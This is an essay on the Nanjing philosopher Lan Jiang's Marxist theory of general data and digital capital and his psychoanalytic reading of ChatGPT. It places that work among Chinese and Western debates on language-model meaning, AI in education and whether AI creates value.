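# Lan Jiang on ChatGPT and generative AI

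## Lan Jiang's theory of digital capitalism before ChatGPT

Lan Jiang (蓝江) is a professor of philosophy at Nanjing University who writes about digital technology from a Marxist standpoint. Lan's earlier work was largely translation and interpretation of the European radical left. According to *蓝江教授的国外马克思主义研究工作述评*, a review of Lan's work in a Fudan University report on foreign Marxism, Lan had translated 19 books by about 2020, nine of them by the French philosopher Alain Badiou. Others were by Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher of language and state power, and Jacques Rancière, a French philosopher of politics and art.

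In 2017 Lan published a first article on digital capitalism, capitalism in which data and networks have become central to profit. Lan came to the subject through biopolitics, the study of how governments manage the life of populations, and treated population statistics, the classic tool of such management, as the origin of digital capitalism. About twenty articles followed, along with a book whose title translates as *General Data, Virtual Bodies and Digital Capital*. The Fudan review dates the book to 2020, but the review is from about then and presents the book as a new release, so it may have come out later.

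All this came before ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of writing. At each point the program predicts the next word or part of a word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what the writer actually wrote, then slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. To answer a question, the trained program calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training, partly on human ratings of its answers, makes it behave like an assistant. Wen Xu (温旭, 2025), in *对象化数智劳动*, lists computing power, algorithms and data as the core elements of such models, and extends Marx by treating the data as a store of past human labour. Lan's theory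 started from the more ordinary traces people leave when they shop, search and chat online.

### From virtual bodies to digital capital

A person uses an online platform through an account with a name, a history, a payment record and perhaps a rating, and other users and the platform's algorithms deal with that account. Lan calls this digital identity a virtual body (虚体). Marx had argued that under capitalism relations between things come to rule relations between people. According to the Fudan review, Lan argued in a 2018 article that the virtual body now rules instead, and that it is hollowing out the flesh-and-blood self behind it. A computer rejecting someone's application because of their credit score helps illustrate the idea, though the example is weak support for a claim as strong as "hollowing out".

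Virtual bodies leave records that accumulate. One person's search for a restaurant has almost no value by itself, but combined with millions of others in cloud data centres, it helps to reveal patterns that none of the searchers know about. Lan calls this pool general data (一般数据). Users' activity produces it, but it comes to exist independently of any user's mind or intentions.

Lan built the concept of general data from two of Marx's concepts, "labour in general" and "value in general". Labour in general is labour considered apart from what it makes. Weaving and mining have little in common, but where everything sells for money, they count as amounts of the same thing. *A Critique of Digital Labor from the Perspective of Historical Materialism* (Lan, 2021) argues that a car journey, a translation and a restaurant search likewise become comparable once devices record them under shared protocols,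 and that general data plays the role in digital capitalism that value in general played in industrial capitalism.

The other source is the "general intellect", Marx's term in the manuscripts of 1857–58 for social knowledge that has become a direct force of production, for instance when engineers build it into machines. Lan takes from it the idea of something that everyone produces together and that then operates in the economy independently of them. Lan disagrees with Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who concluded from the general intellect that "immaterial" labour, the making of images, knowledge and feelings, now leads the economy. Lan replies that every screen still depends on factories, ports and warehouses, which networks have reorganised rather than replaced.

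The parallel between general data and labour in general is loose. Money gives labour a quantity, so that one day's work can be worth twice another's, but a shared data format does not do this for data, and it is hard to say what twice as much general data would be. Lan's 2021 article offers something closer to a yes-or-no test of whether an activity leaves usable data behind. Lan's example of one that does not is an accidental sneeze, although some devices already log coughs at night. The lack of a quantity matters later, when the argument turns to value.

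General data becomes digital capital when companies seize the pool of data and profit from it. The Fudan review describes this as Lan's third dominant form of capital, after industrial and financial capital. The pool links its contributors in a network that has a power none of them has separately, and this power extends to industrial and financial firms. Whoever can own and use it holds digital capital, so the mere existence of data is not enough. *The rise of digital capitalism and the social changes it caused* (Ding and Chai, 2023) cites a 2018 text by an author named Lan, presumably Lan Jiang, for the point that in the 1990s data and information were only elements of capital and could not yet act as capital themselves.

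Lan calls the result for the people who produced the data digital alienation. The young Marx used "alienation" to describe workers whose product confronts them as a foreign power. In Lan's version the product is data, and the alienation comes from separating it from its producers. Lan attributes this alienation to the relations of production, and distinguishes this diagnosis from a line of criticism going back to the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács that blames the productive forces. If digital technology itself were at fault, the sensible response would be to log off. Lan rejects that conclusion in the 2021 article, which holds that leaving no data is not the way to escape alienation.

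An example from the same article, ordering vegetables online, illustrates the whole sequence. Lan writes that buying a radish at a street market in the 1980s was only consumption. Suppose that a woman now orders white radishes through an app. The app deals with her virtual body, which includes her address, her past orders and the seconds she spent looking at the price. Her order is combined with tens of thousands of others to show how many radishes her district eats. Lan describes growers using such totals to decide how much to plant and avoid a glut, while sensors record the sunlight, rain and soil of each plot. The totals are general data. If one company controls them and makes growers pay for access, they work as digital capital. Suppose further (this part is invented) that the company learns from the pooled data that customers with her habits seldom compare prices, and starts charging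 her more. Data she helped to create is then used against her, and she can neither inspect it nor challenge how it is used.

### Are users' traces labour?

The most contested point in the theory is whether the woman with the radishes has done any work. In 2021 Lan argues on historical grounds that she has. In *The German Ideology*, Marx distinguished activity (*Tätigkeit*) from labour (*Arbeit*). Lan illustrates the difference with a girl who weaves a crown of flowers for her own hair. If she made flower crowns in a workshop, her fingers would move in the same way, but she would be labouring, because the division of labour would have separated this activity from the rest of her life and given it power over her. So nothing in an activity itself makes it labour. Under industrial capitalism, an activity counted as labour if it produced value. Lan argues that under digital capitalism it counts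 if it produces usable data, so searching for a product is now labour.

Several Chinese Marxists reject this kind of claim, mostly without naming Lan. In the abstract of *数据资本的利润来源及其极化效应* (2022), Song Xianping (宋宪萍) argues that the value of data depends on the socially necessary labour time that goes into producing them, not on how long users spend online. For Song, the profit comes from the surplus labour of data workers, the work they do beyond what their wages cover, and machine learning changes the means of making that profit but not its source. Yu Bin (余斌, 2021), in *"数字劳动"与"数字资本"的政治经济学分析*, goes further and calls "digital labour" and "digital capital" improper terms, because data are only an object of labour, the thing people work on. More recently, Xu Yanru (徐艳如, 2025), in *当代西方左翼学者视域中的数字商品、数字劳动和数字资本*, faulted Western left-wing scholars for never settling whether unwaged digital activity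 creates surplus value and for treating digital capital as an independent form of capital, and both criticisms could also be made of Lan's theory.

Liu Haoyan (刘皓琰), by contrast, argues in *信息产品与平台经济中的非雇佣剥削* that digital labour is the source of the value of information products and that platforms exploit ordinary users as unpaid workers. The fullest reply is Chen and Lan's *Data, Labor, and Platform Capital*, a later article whose second author, "Jiang Lan", appears to be Lan Jiang in Western name order. In 2021 Lan had quoted, without objection, the Canadian theorist Nick Srnicek's comparison of data with oil, a raw material that firms extract and refine. Chen and Lan call the comparison "highly misleading" because it makes data look like a natural resource that is free for the taking. They then argue that digital labour, provided the term is confined to digital capitalism, meets three conditions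 for productive labour in Marx's sense: it makes something useful, it does so inside capitalist production, and its direct aim and product are surplus value.

This is a convincing argument against the oil comparison. Wang Chen (王晨, 2026), in *A Three-Fold Logical Critique of the Metaphorical Narrative*, adds a political reason to distrust the comparison: calling data ownerless makes it easier to justify taking them.

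It is much weaker against Song. The fact that data come from human activity does not show that the activity creates value. The passage of Marx that Chen and Lan rely on counts labour as productive only when capital consumes the worker's labour-power directly in production, and the woman with the radishes has not sold her time to anyone. Chen and Lan show that the platform as a whole aims at surplus value, which Song would hardly deny. The flower crown may justify calling what users do "labour", but Song's argument is about a quantity, and a yes-or-no test for data cannot provide one. Chen and Lan even allow that the conditions for turning general data directly into profit "may never arrive".

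A better defence would give up the claim about value and keep the rest. Song sets monopoly aside at the start of the argument, but a company with exclusive control of the pool makes its money from monopoly. Yu thinks it more accurate to compare the digital realm to land than to capital, and accepts that exploiting employees is not the only way digital companies exploit people. A landowner can charge rent for a fertile field without having made it so. Similarly, a platform could charge for access to general data while the value it collects comes from labour elsewhere, on farms and in warehouses. Users would still face a power that they had built but did not control, which is all that digital alienation requires. This defence would lose the more ambitious half of the theory, in which general data replaces value as the principle that organises production. Lan's later work gives more weight to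 ownership in any case. The abstract of Lan's *Neo-feudalism and Its Historical Mysteries* (2025) identifies the conversion of the "cloud" into private property as the core of "neo-feudalism", the idea that capitalism is sliding back into a society of lords and serfs.

### Sharing general data

Lan proposes to address the problem of who holds the data by sharing general data. The Fudan review traces this idea through several texts. Lan first suggested that data produced jointly by virtual bodies should also be held jointly. Lan then developed this into "collaborative sharing", which would break the digital monopolies by returning the data network to the individuals connected through it, and later spoke of a "communism of sharing".

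The proposal presupposes that pooled data can exist without being capital. Wang Wenchen (王文臣) and Ma Mengxue (马梦雪) (2022), in *论大数据作为生产要素的资本化及其双重影响*, give some grounds for this. They distinguish data as such, which produce nothing, from data as a factor of production and from data as capital. They also cite China's online government service portals as platforms whose effects differ from those of digital capital. The radish totals could help growers just as well if a public body published them.

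It is less clear how much this would change. If every grower and rival shop could see the totals, the company would lose its exclusive view of demand, but it would still own the app, the vans and the warehouses. Lan argued against Hardt and Negri that such things matter. *Is Digital Socialism Scientific Socialism*, a critique of foreign left-wing proposals, argues in its abstract that "digital socialism" generally fails because it leaves capitalist relations of production basically intact. The paper is not aimed at Lan, but sharing that meant only open access would fail for the same reason. Handing back the network itself sounds more like a transfer of ownership. Somebody would then have to run the servers and decide who may use what, and the Fudan review's account of the proposal includes no institutions for doing so.

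Lan also offers a rival way out. In the 2018 article on virtual bodies, Lan takes Agamben's figure of *homo sacer*, a person whom the law has cast out and left open to violence, and turns it into a "monster" that roams outside the orderly world of digital interfaces and might wreck it. The Fudan review describes this monster as the only workable path beyond digital capitalism, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the network and share it.

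The sharing proposal had a possible role for AI at least two years before ChatGPT appeared. In an article on artificial intelligence and the possibility of a future socialism, Lan asked whether people could use AI to simulate how a socialist society would turn out, given enough data and feedback and sufficiently intelligent computation. Economists had argued since the 1920s over whether any planner could gather enough information to run an economy without markets. Growers who plant to match a district's orders already do a little of what the planners had in mind.

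## Language, meaning and fantasy in Lan Jiang's 2023 article on ChatGPT

Lan's article on AI and socialism treated the computer as a tool that might or might not be able to do a job. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, Lan turned to what people imagine when they talk about such a machine. *ChatGPT 是否会吞噬我们的剩余快感*, whose English title is *Will ChatGPT Swallow Our Surplus Enjoyment*, takes its vocabulary from psychoanalysis, chiefly from the French analyst Jacques Lacan and Slavoj Žižek, the Slovenian philosopher who built a theory of ideology on Lacan's ideas. Its abstract sets out the whole argument in a few dense sentences, without examples or any mention of data, ownership or digital capital.

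### Giving the machine a face

Lacan held that a child becomes a person by entering a system that existed before the child did: a language, a family name, and rules about who may say what to whom. He called this the symbolic order. According to Lan's abstract, people who debate ChatGPT are really discussing something they have given a face, and so a place in their own symbolic order, rather than the actual program.

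Lan calls this 颜貌化, translated as "face-painting" in the English abstract. Lan probably took the term from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who argued that a face is less a part of the body than a pattern that a society imposes on something to interpret it as a person.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job. It replies with four tidy paragraphs, opening with some sympathy. He thanks it, and when he asks again, he apologises for going on about it. He has imagined a face for the source of the text, roughly that of a patient counsellor, a role that already exists in his society.

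In the abstract, the machine with a face next becomes a "sublime object", Žižek's term for an ordinary thing that seems to hold extraordinary power because of a collective fantasy. His usual example is money. Everyone knows that a coin is metal that wears down, yet people treat it as though it contained something that could never wear down. Similarly, the man in the example would tell a friend that the chatbot is software, but he still hesitates to go against its advice because he senses "AI" behind the chat window, the thing in the headlines that has supposedly read everything.

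Lan thinks this reverence involves a loss, which the abstract calls castration. Lacan uses the term for the loss that a person accepts on entering the symbolic order, where a child has to ask for what it wants in other people's words, and some of the wanting does not fit into them. People who make ChatGPT sublime accept such a loss again and "huddle" inside the order's limits. When the man rewrites his trouble as a prompt, with two options and a salary for each, he leaves out a dislike of the office that he has never managed to put into words. He also begins to think of his hunches as merely human.

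Jiang's abstract describes the result as an Oedipal trap. Oedipus left home to escape an oracle's prophecy that he would kill his father, but leaving led him to kill a stranger on the road who turned out to be his father. The abstract does not specify the corresponding fate for ChatGPT users, but the example suggests one. The man consulted the machine because he was afraid of deciding badly, and each decision he hands over leaves him with less practice at deciding.

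This person is recognisable, but it is unclear how many users resemble him. Someone who asks a chatbot what to cook with leftover rice may revere it no more than they would a cookbook. The abstract refers to "people" and "the human subject" in general and gives no evidence of how common the fantasy is.

### Surplus enjoyment and the way out

The article's title refers to an idea that Lacan modelled on Marx's surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond their wages. For Lacan, giving something up for the sake of the symbolic order also produces an excess, which is the satisfaction of giving it up. A strict dieter, for example, may come to enjoy the strictness more than any meal. The man with the chatbot has his answer within ten minutes, but two hours later he is still refining the prompt and asking for one more list, and by then his pleasure comes from submitting questions.

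Lan proposes to extend the notion of surplus enjoyment so that people can reimagine AI on several symbolic levels. In the abstract, Lan does not name the levels or ask people to give up the fantasy and see only the machine. A Lacanian could hardly ask for that, since Lacan thought that some fantasy supports everyone's sense of reality. The proposal could mean that the man sees the chatbot in several ways, such as a thesaurus for feelings, a game, or a product whose maker may profit if he keeps typing. He would still enjoy using it, but no single image would have the authority of "AI".

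The abstract's last sentence makes this less reassuring, because Lan warns there that once people turn AI into a sublime object again, they accept a new symbolic order and become the kind of subject that goes with it. A man who stops revering the counsellor and starts revering his "second brain" has become a different sort of person, perhaps a worse one. The abstract doesn't explain how to tell a real reimagining from replacing one idol with another.

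Other Lacanians have been more willing than Lan to make claims about the machine itself, and they disagree. An article in The Philosophical Salon reports an argument by Rousselle and Murphy that ChatGPT "is an unconscious", because its slips and stupidities express what people repress. Žižek, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, suggests that AI agents may be like dogs, which Lacan thought had a superego, the inner voice of command, but no unconscious. According to Yuxuan Zhang's *Do Transformers Dream of Real Sheep?*, Žižek had argued in 2020 that a machine able to decode every human thought would still miss the unconscious, which takes shape only in retrospect as words follow one another. Since Lacanian concepts can lead to such different conclusions about the machine, Lan was probably wise to focus on its users.

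Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan University, raises a similar worry without relying on psychoanalysis. In *"常人""自欺"与聊天软件* (2023), Xu argues that chatbots mechanically copy the opinions of what Martin Heidegger called the "they", the anonymous public whose views people adopt without noticing. Xu also argues that chatbots encourage self-deception, a concept taken from Jean-Paul Sartre. Xu blames the technology more than Lan does. Lan thinks the problem starts with the place people give the machine, so a better chatbot would not solve it.

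### Do language models mean what they say?

In the abstract, Lan does not discuss whether the man's chatbot understands its own advice or how a model handles language, although "machine learning" is among the article's keywords. Lan does not seem to have set out a view on these questions elsewhere. Other philosophers and linguists have, and their answers affect how much of the user's attitude is fantasy.

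Xu Yingjin argues in *人工智能可能具有想象力吗?* (2023) that a system without a body cannot grasp expressions whose meaning rests on bodily feeling. Xu starts from Miki Kiyoshi, a Japanese philosopher of the 1930s and 1940s who held that imagination joins feeling to reasoning in people who act on the world. Xu then compares ChatGPT to Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a room without colours and has learned the whole theory of colour from books. She can say that red light has the longest visible wavelength, but she cannot picture red, and on leaving the room she would not know which traffic light means she should brake.

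Xu also asked ChatGPT for a scene in which Brutus kills Caesar partly because both love the same woman. ChatGPT had Brutus announce his jealousy openly, which no statesman would do in public. Xu points out that people avoid naming what they are ashamed of, and that what they talk about instead depends on the conversation, so Xu doubts that statistics over more text would help. Xu argues that adding cameras and other sensors would not be enough either, because people link sensation to words through schematic images, which connecting a sensor to a language model does not supply. For example, the image underlying "enter" is of an object moving along a path into a container.

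The Brutus scene came from one prompt to an early 2023 chatbot, and later versions can improve on clumsy dialogue. The argument from the body does not depend on that scene. But the example of Mary is weak support for Xu. She lacks the experience of seeing colour, yet she answers every question about it correctly, and it would be odd to say that her sentences about red mean nothing. People blind from birth also talk sensibly about colours.

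The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林) argues this point in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (2025). Yuan criticizes the "Chinese room", the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols, without understanding them. Yuan prefers Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Descriptions in text are like the shadows, and a language model can use them to build an approximate picture of the world that cast them. Yuan works through sentences containing "table" and "hungry" to show how much text reveals about how people deal with objects and their own sensations. Writers have often described hungry people looking for food and snapping at their families, so a model trained on such writing can learn how hunger affects people without feeling it.

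In a companion article, *从三种复杂句看ChatGPT是不是随机鹦鹉?* (2025), Yuan tested whether ChatGPT is a "stochastic parrot". The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues introduced this phrase in 2021 for a system that stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning. On their view, readers supply the coherence they see in the output. Yuan questioned ChatGPT about three kinds of difficult sentence: ones with ambiguous reference, "garden-path" sentences that lead readers into a wrong first analysis, and sentences with clauses nested inside clauses.

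Yuan thought ChatGPT handled reference well. It found two of three possible readings of a Chinese sentence about Tolkien's objection to biographies, and said which was more natural. When Yuan asked what "It" referred to in an English passage on tunnelling machines, ChatGPT first chose the machines. Yuan objected that "it" is singular and the machines plural, and ChatGPT switched to the right answer, their research and development. Yuan takes the correction as a sign of understanding, because ChatGPT had to know that a pronoun agrees in number with its noun, but the objection had already supplied most of that information.

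ChatGPT had mixed results on garden-path sentences. It correctly interpreted a line about a hand passing through someone's black hair, from a 1982 pop song by the Taiwanese singer Luo Dayou. It misinterpreted a line by the novelist Lin Jinlan that means, roughly, that one of the mouths cursing you is mine. ChatGPT's answer was that somebody was directing the cursing from behind the scenes. Yuan excuses this mistake because the line had baffled human readers too.

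Nested clauses caused ChatGPT trouble only when they interrupted one another. It translated a long chain of the form "they know we know they are lying" and correctly concluded that they were lying. When Yuan replaced "know" with 以为, a verb that often implies the belief was false, ChatGPT missed the implication. The hardest item, taken from a linguist's book, was a sentence about a man, a woman, a child and a bird in which each clause splits the one around it. The sentence lacks a verb, apparently because the linguist lost count. ChatGPT described the grammar as correct and supplied the missing verb without mentioning that it was missing.

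Yuan concludes that ChatGPT can grasp the linguistic meaning of sentences but not necessarily what speakers hint at, or what the words feel like to someone with a body. A person who hears the word "tickle" may start to squirm, which a model can't do because it has no body. The evidence for this division is thin. Yuan chose a small number of sentences by hand, several of them from well-known texts that may have been in the model's training data, along with discussion of them. Yuan reports no scores and does not name the version of ChatGPT. The dialogues appear to date from 2024, so they describe a much weaker program than those of late 2026.

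They do count against the crudest form of the parrot theory, since a reader's goodwill cannot explain why ChatGPT got the hand and the hair the right way round. The linguist Zhan Weidong (詹卫东) is more cautious in *从范式嬗变看语言学与人工智能的融合路径* (2026). He thinks models still fall short of native speakers on regularities that the surface patterns of text do not fully express. The mistake with 以为 may be a small example.

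In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that a language model cannot plausibly have those intentions. On this view, passing a test of comprehension would not show that a model's outputs have meaning. The argument is tidy, but its conclusion is hard to accept. A meaningless sentence cannot be false, yet a traveller who misses a train because a chatbot gave the wrong time will call the chatbot's sentence false.

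Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, reject the view that words need a speaker behind them to have meaning. They observe that people who dismiss the model as a fake and people who hail it as a mind both assume a gap between what it appears to be and what it really is. They trace this assumption, and with it the Chinese room, back to Plato's cave, the image that Yuan wants to keep. Following Jacques Derrida and Roland Barthes, they hold that a text gets its meaning from its relations to other texts and from the people who read it, whoever or whatever produced it. A dictionary similarly defines every word using other words. On this account, the man's chatbot gives him meaningful advice, and he and the program make the meaning together.

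Lan's abstract opens by contrasting the "real existence" of ChatGPT with the object people have made of it, a contrast that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to give up. Lan could fairly reply that a Lacanian fantasy is more than an illusion, because it shapes how people act. But anyone who claims that the public is not discussing the real machine still has to know at least roughly what that machine can do, and the abstract contains no such description.

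### Real ability and the fantasy about it

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reported computer checks that also confirmed it.

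Because Lean rejects invalid steps, the coherence of this proof does not depend on a reader's wish to find sense in it. Xu wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT cannot go beyond its training text, but no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *对大语言模型之经验论前提的反思* (2025), Xu still held that such models lack real imagination and the capacity to think about what is not the case. The proof makes that hard to maintain for mathematics, where a common method is to suppose something false and see what follows. Xu's point about bodily feeling still stands, since proving a theorem about primes does not require such feeling. The proof also gives some support to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's description of people and programs as co-authors. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near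 the end.

The result is awkward for Lan in a different way. A sublime object is supposed to be an ordinary thing, like the coin, that fantasy makes extraordinary. In June 2023, the belief that a chatbot's successors would soon settle the most famous problem in mathematics would have been a good example of such a fantasy, yet it was correct. Explaining why people believe something does not show that the belief is false, and anyone who had read Lan's argument as a reason to expect little from the machine would have made a bad forecast.

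Lan could reply well with a remark of Lacan's about a jealous husband, which Žižek often repeats: even if his wife really is unfaithful, his jealousy is still pathological, because it never depended on the facts. In the same way, the man with the chatbot may read about the Riemann hypothesis and trust the chatbot's career advice more than before, although a proof about prime numbers has no bearing on his job. The chatbot's real ability in one field would then strengthen the fantasy that it knows everything.

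But if the fantasy can persist whatever the machine does, only facts about users can confirm or refute the diagnosis. One could compare, field by field, how far people follow a chatbot's advice with how often the advice is right. If people trusted chatbots much more than their accuracy warranted, and extended that trust from mathematics to marriages and careers, that would support Lan. If the man accepted the chatbot's answers about prime numbers but asked a friend about his job, Lan would have much less to explain.

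## Knowledge work, education and the ownership of generative AI

Universities are a good place to look for people who trust chatbots too much, since a student who lets a chatbot write an essay misses the practice the teacher intended. Lan's known texts on generative AI barely touch on this. The abstract of Lan's 2023 article on ChatGPT mentions neither teaching nor research. The other text, *From Reality to Actuality* (Lan, 2024), is about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and its abstract does not mention education, labour or ownership. Lan may discuss these subjects in a 2024 book listed by Wen Xu, whose title translates as *How Should We Think about Global Digital Capitalism?*

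When Sora appeared, some people concluded that reality had collapsed. Lan replies that the opposition between virtual and real is a product of modern rationalist philosophy, and that people reach reality only through fictions. Lan prefers the theory of the German philosopher Markus Gabriel, for whom things are real relative to a "field of meaning". The witches in *Macbeth* are real in the play but not in Scottish parish records. Lan thinks that AI video creates new fields of meaning without destroying the old ones. This is a sensible answer to the panic, but the abstract does not address the problem historians face when something moves from one field into another, for example when a generated film of a 1930s street turns up in an archive as footage.

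Lan's earlier theory of general data, the pool that users' activity produces, has implications for scholarship that Lan does not draw in either abstract. Suppose a historian uses a chatbot to translate a letter and corrects its mistakes. The company could add those corrections to millions of others, train its next model on them, and sell the university a subscription to that model. If this inference from the theory is right, the historian would mainly lose control over the record of how scholars work, and a university should care a great deal about who keeps the logs.

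### Knowledge made by people and machines

Wang Jinlin (王金林), a philosopher at Fudan University, focuses on how scholars produce knowledge and leaves ownership aside. In *"生成式理性"* (2025), Wang argues that language models are moving knowledge production from the individual mind to a joint process. An idea may now depend on the person who wrote the prompt, the people who assembled the training texts, the model's design and the computation. Wang therefore treats authorship as a function spread across all of them. Because a model can produce plausible claims with no source behind them, reviewers should check how a text was produced as well as whether its argument holds.

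Wang Jinlin calls the underlying capacity "generative rationality", a form of reasoning that needs no conscious subject and works only in exchange with people. Schools should therefore spend less time on fixed content and more on teaching students to write good prompts, understand how AI produces its output and combine that output with their own judgement.

The evidence that Wang Jinlin cites for the new partnership is mixed. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked readers to pick Dennett's real answer out of five. Wang Jinlin reports that experts on Dennett did only slightly better than chance, but in the published study they were right about half the time, while guessing would have been right one time in five. Chenglei Si and colleagues had reviewers rate research ideas without knowing whether they came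 from people or a language model. The model's ideas scored well for novelty but somewhat worse for feasibility. Robert Smithson and Adam Zweber had students hold philosophical dialogues with a chatbot over several terms, and reported better critical thinking among those who received careful guidance.

In interviews by Maria Gretzky and Gideon Dishon, which Wang Jinlin also cites, some academics treated the model as a huge store of knowledge and others as something close to a conversation partner. Only the second group had clearly given it a face in Lan's sense, so Lan's 2023 article is too broad, even about scholars, when it refers to "people" without qualification.

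Wang Jinlin's list of contributors omits the company that owns the model, which Lan would look for first. That company can alter or withdraw the model, and then nobody outside can repeat the process that a reviewer is supposed to check. Wu Jing (吴静, 2023), in *通用人工智能會預設一種"公理化"的普遍性嗎?*, gives a Marxist version of this worry. Wu argues that language models treat all language and experience as comparable data, which makes knowledge production more closed and centralised, and attributes this to the worldwide spread of capitalist production. The reduction to comparable data resembles Lan's account of general data. But a closed company and a uniform method are separate problems, since a publicly owned model could still give every student the same bland reading of a poem.

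Huang Shijin (黄时进, 2024) worries more about the scholars themselves, warning in the abstract of *"助"与"替"* that excessive use of AI can replace reading, writing and thinking until academic abilities decay. Testing this claim requires knowing how students use AI.

### The Nanjing essay contest

In spring 2026 the School of History at Nanjing University, Lan's university, launched a contest called "I Use AI to Write History". According to 紫牛新闻's *南京大学"我用AI写历史"论文竞赛结果揭晓* (2026), nearly 900 undergraduates from across China registered. The organisers encouraged them to use AI as much as they liked, provided they disclosed everything. A platform built by the university recorded their searches, their questions and the AI's answers.

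Some students submitted a few pages of logs, which showed that they had generated a draft with one click and edited it lightly. Others, for a paper of ten-odd pages, submitted over a hundred pages of dialogue in which they repeatedly checked sources and revised their arguments. The platform restricted the AI to a fixed body of material to prevent invented references, but some students used other tools without checking the output and handed in work with factual errors and non-existent sources.

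More than 50 experts and an AI grader marked the papers independently, and the organisers averaged the two results. The AI's median mark was 86 and the experts' was 80, and the two sets of marks were only weakly correlated. A paper on the heron patterns of a Western Han bronze drum ranked highly with the experts but got a low mark from the AI. The reverse was true of a paper on Ming firearms in the war in Annam, now northern Vietnam. Wang Tao, the vice-dean who started the contest, suspects that the AI rewarded structure and citation while the experts looked for historical thinking.

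That may be right, but a weak correlation is poor evidence for it. The experts differed among themselves by more than 20 points on 38 papers, or 18% of the total. (This implies a total of only about 210 papers, so most registered students probably never submitted one.) Noisy marks correlate weakly with everything. The highest correlation one can expect between two graders is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability means the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between papers. With invented reliabilities of 0.5 for the experts and 0.9 for the AI, the highest expected correlation would be √0.45, or about 0.67, even if both valued exactly the same things.

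Wang Tao concludes that the traditional course essay is becoming a less effective test of students, because undergraduates in a hurry can now produce respectable papers with AI. He sees no need for a second contest. The experts' difficulties support him, since even with the full logs they could not tell how much of the thinking was the student's, and an ordinary teacher has only the essay.

The contest can't show whether AI improved the papers or weakened the students' own skills, because it had no comparison group writing without AI and no supervised test afterwards. 紫牛新闻 also doesn't report the most useful figure, the marks of the one-click papers. If those did as well as the papers developed through a hundred pages of dialogue, the course essay is hard to defend as a form of assessment. If they did badly, teachers can still learn something from the finished text.

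In *超越外部视角*, Yu Jianxing (郁建兴) and Liu Yuxuan (刘宇轩) (2026) offer a way to tell which of these findings will last. They complain that social scientists mistake passing defects of language models for laws of society, and they ask of each defect whether more computing power could remove it and whether companies have a commercial reason to fix it. Invented references are a passing defect by both tests. The difficulty of seeing a student's thinking behind a polished essay is a lasting problem, since better models make it worse.

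The organisers plan to publish all the papers, logs and marks, so teachers elsewhere will be able to look up the one-click papers. This comes close to what Lan proposed for general data, because the students produced the records together, a public university holds them, and anyone may use them. Nothing suggests that Lan was involved. Students who used outside tools left the equivalent records with those tools' owners.

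### Does generative AI create value?

Marxists who write about generative AI disagree over what kind of thing a model is. Marx held that a machine gradually passes the value of the labour that made it on to its products and adds no new value. Fan Wenxin (范文欣, 2024) applies this to generative AI in the abstract of *自主劳动还是自动生产?*, where he argues that a model is an intelligent machine and not an intelligent person, so it makes useful things but creates neither value nor surplus value.

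In Fan's view, capital still gains from AI through what Marx called relative surplus value. Suppose workers need four hours of an eight-hour day to produce the equivalent of their wages. If AI makes the goods they live on cheaper, so that three hours are enough, employers get five hours of surplus labour instead of four without lengthening the day.

In *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究*, Xiao Feng (肖峰, 2024) describes a large model as both a product of past labour and a tool, but one that can learn and develop, which blurs the boundary between the stored labour in machines and the living labour of workers. Fan could answer that a model does not normally rewrite itself while it chats, and that engineers have to train the next version. This answer weakens as AI systems take over more of the engineering, unless Fan defines value as something only human beings create, in which case no discovery about AI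 could count against the claim.

Wen Xu agrees with Fan that value still comes from human labour, and adds a criticism that seems aimed at Lan. Wen writes that the creative source of large-model production is the labour of people interacting with the machine rather than "general data", which is Lan's term, though Wen does not name Lan at that point. The criticism is only partly fair, because Lan also traces general data to human activity. They differ over whether the pooled data has a power beyond that of the separate contributions. Language models support Lan's view that it does, since a program can learn to translate from the patterns in billions of pages but not from any single writer's emails.

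Wen also offers an explanation for the awe that Lan's 2023 article describes. The answer on the screen carries no trace of the people whose past work made it possible, and users mistake the results of that work for properties of the model. On this account, the sublime object comes from the way companies produce and sell models. The account also suggests showing users whose work they are drawing on, a remedy that Lan's abstract lacks.

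Zhang Zhipeng's (张志鹏, 2024) argument is more pressing for people who write, translate or program for a living. Hardt and Negri had urged such workers to "take back fixed capital", that is, to win control of the products and skills of their own immaterial labour. Zhang Zhipeng objects in the abstract of *重思"夺回固定资本"* that capitalists can now build those skills into generative AI and use it to suppress resistance. A translation agency whose staff threaten to strike, for example, can point to software that can do their work. This objection is more serious than Lan's, which was that the digital economy still needs factories and ports, because it applies to the workers in whom Hardt and Negri had placed their hopes.

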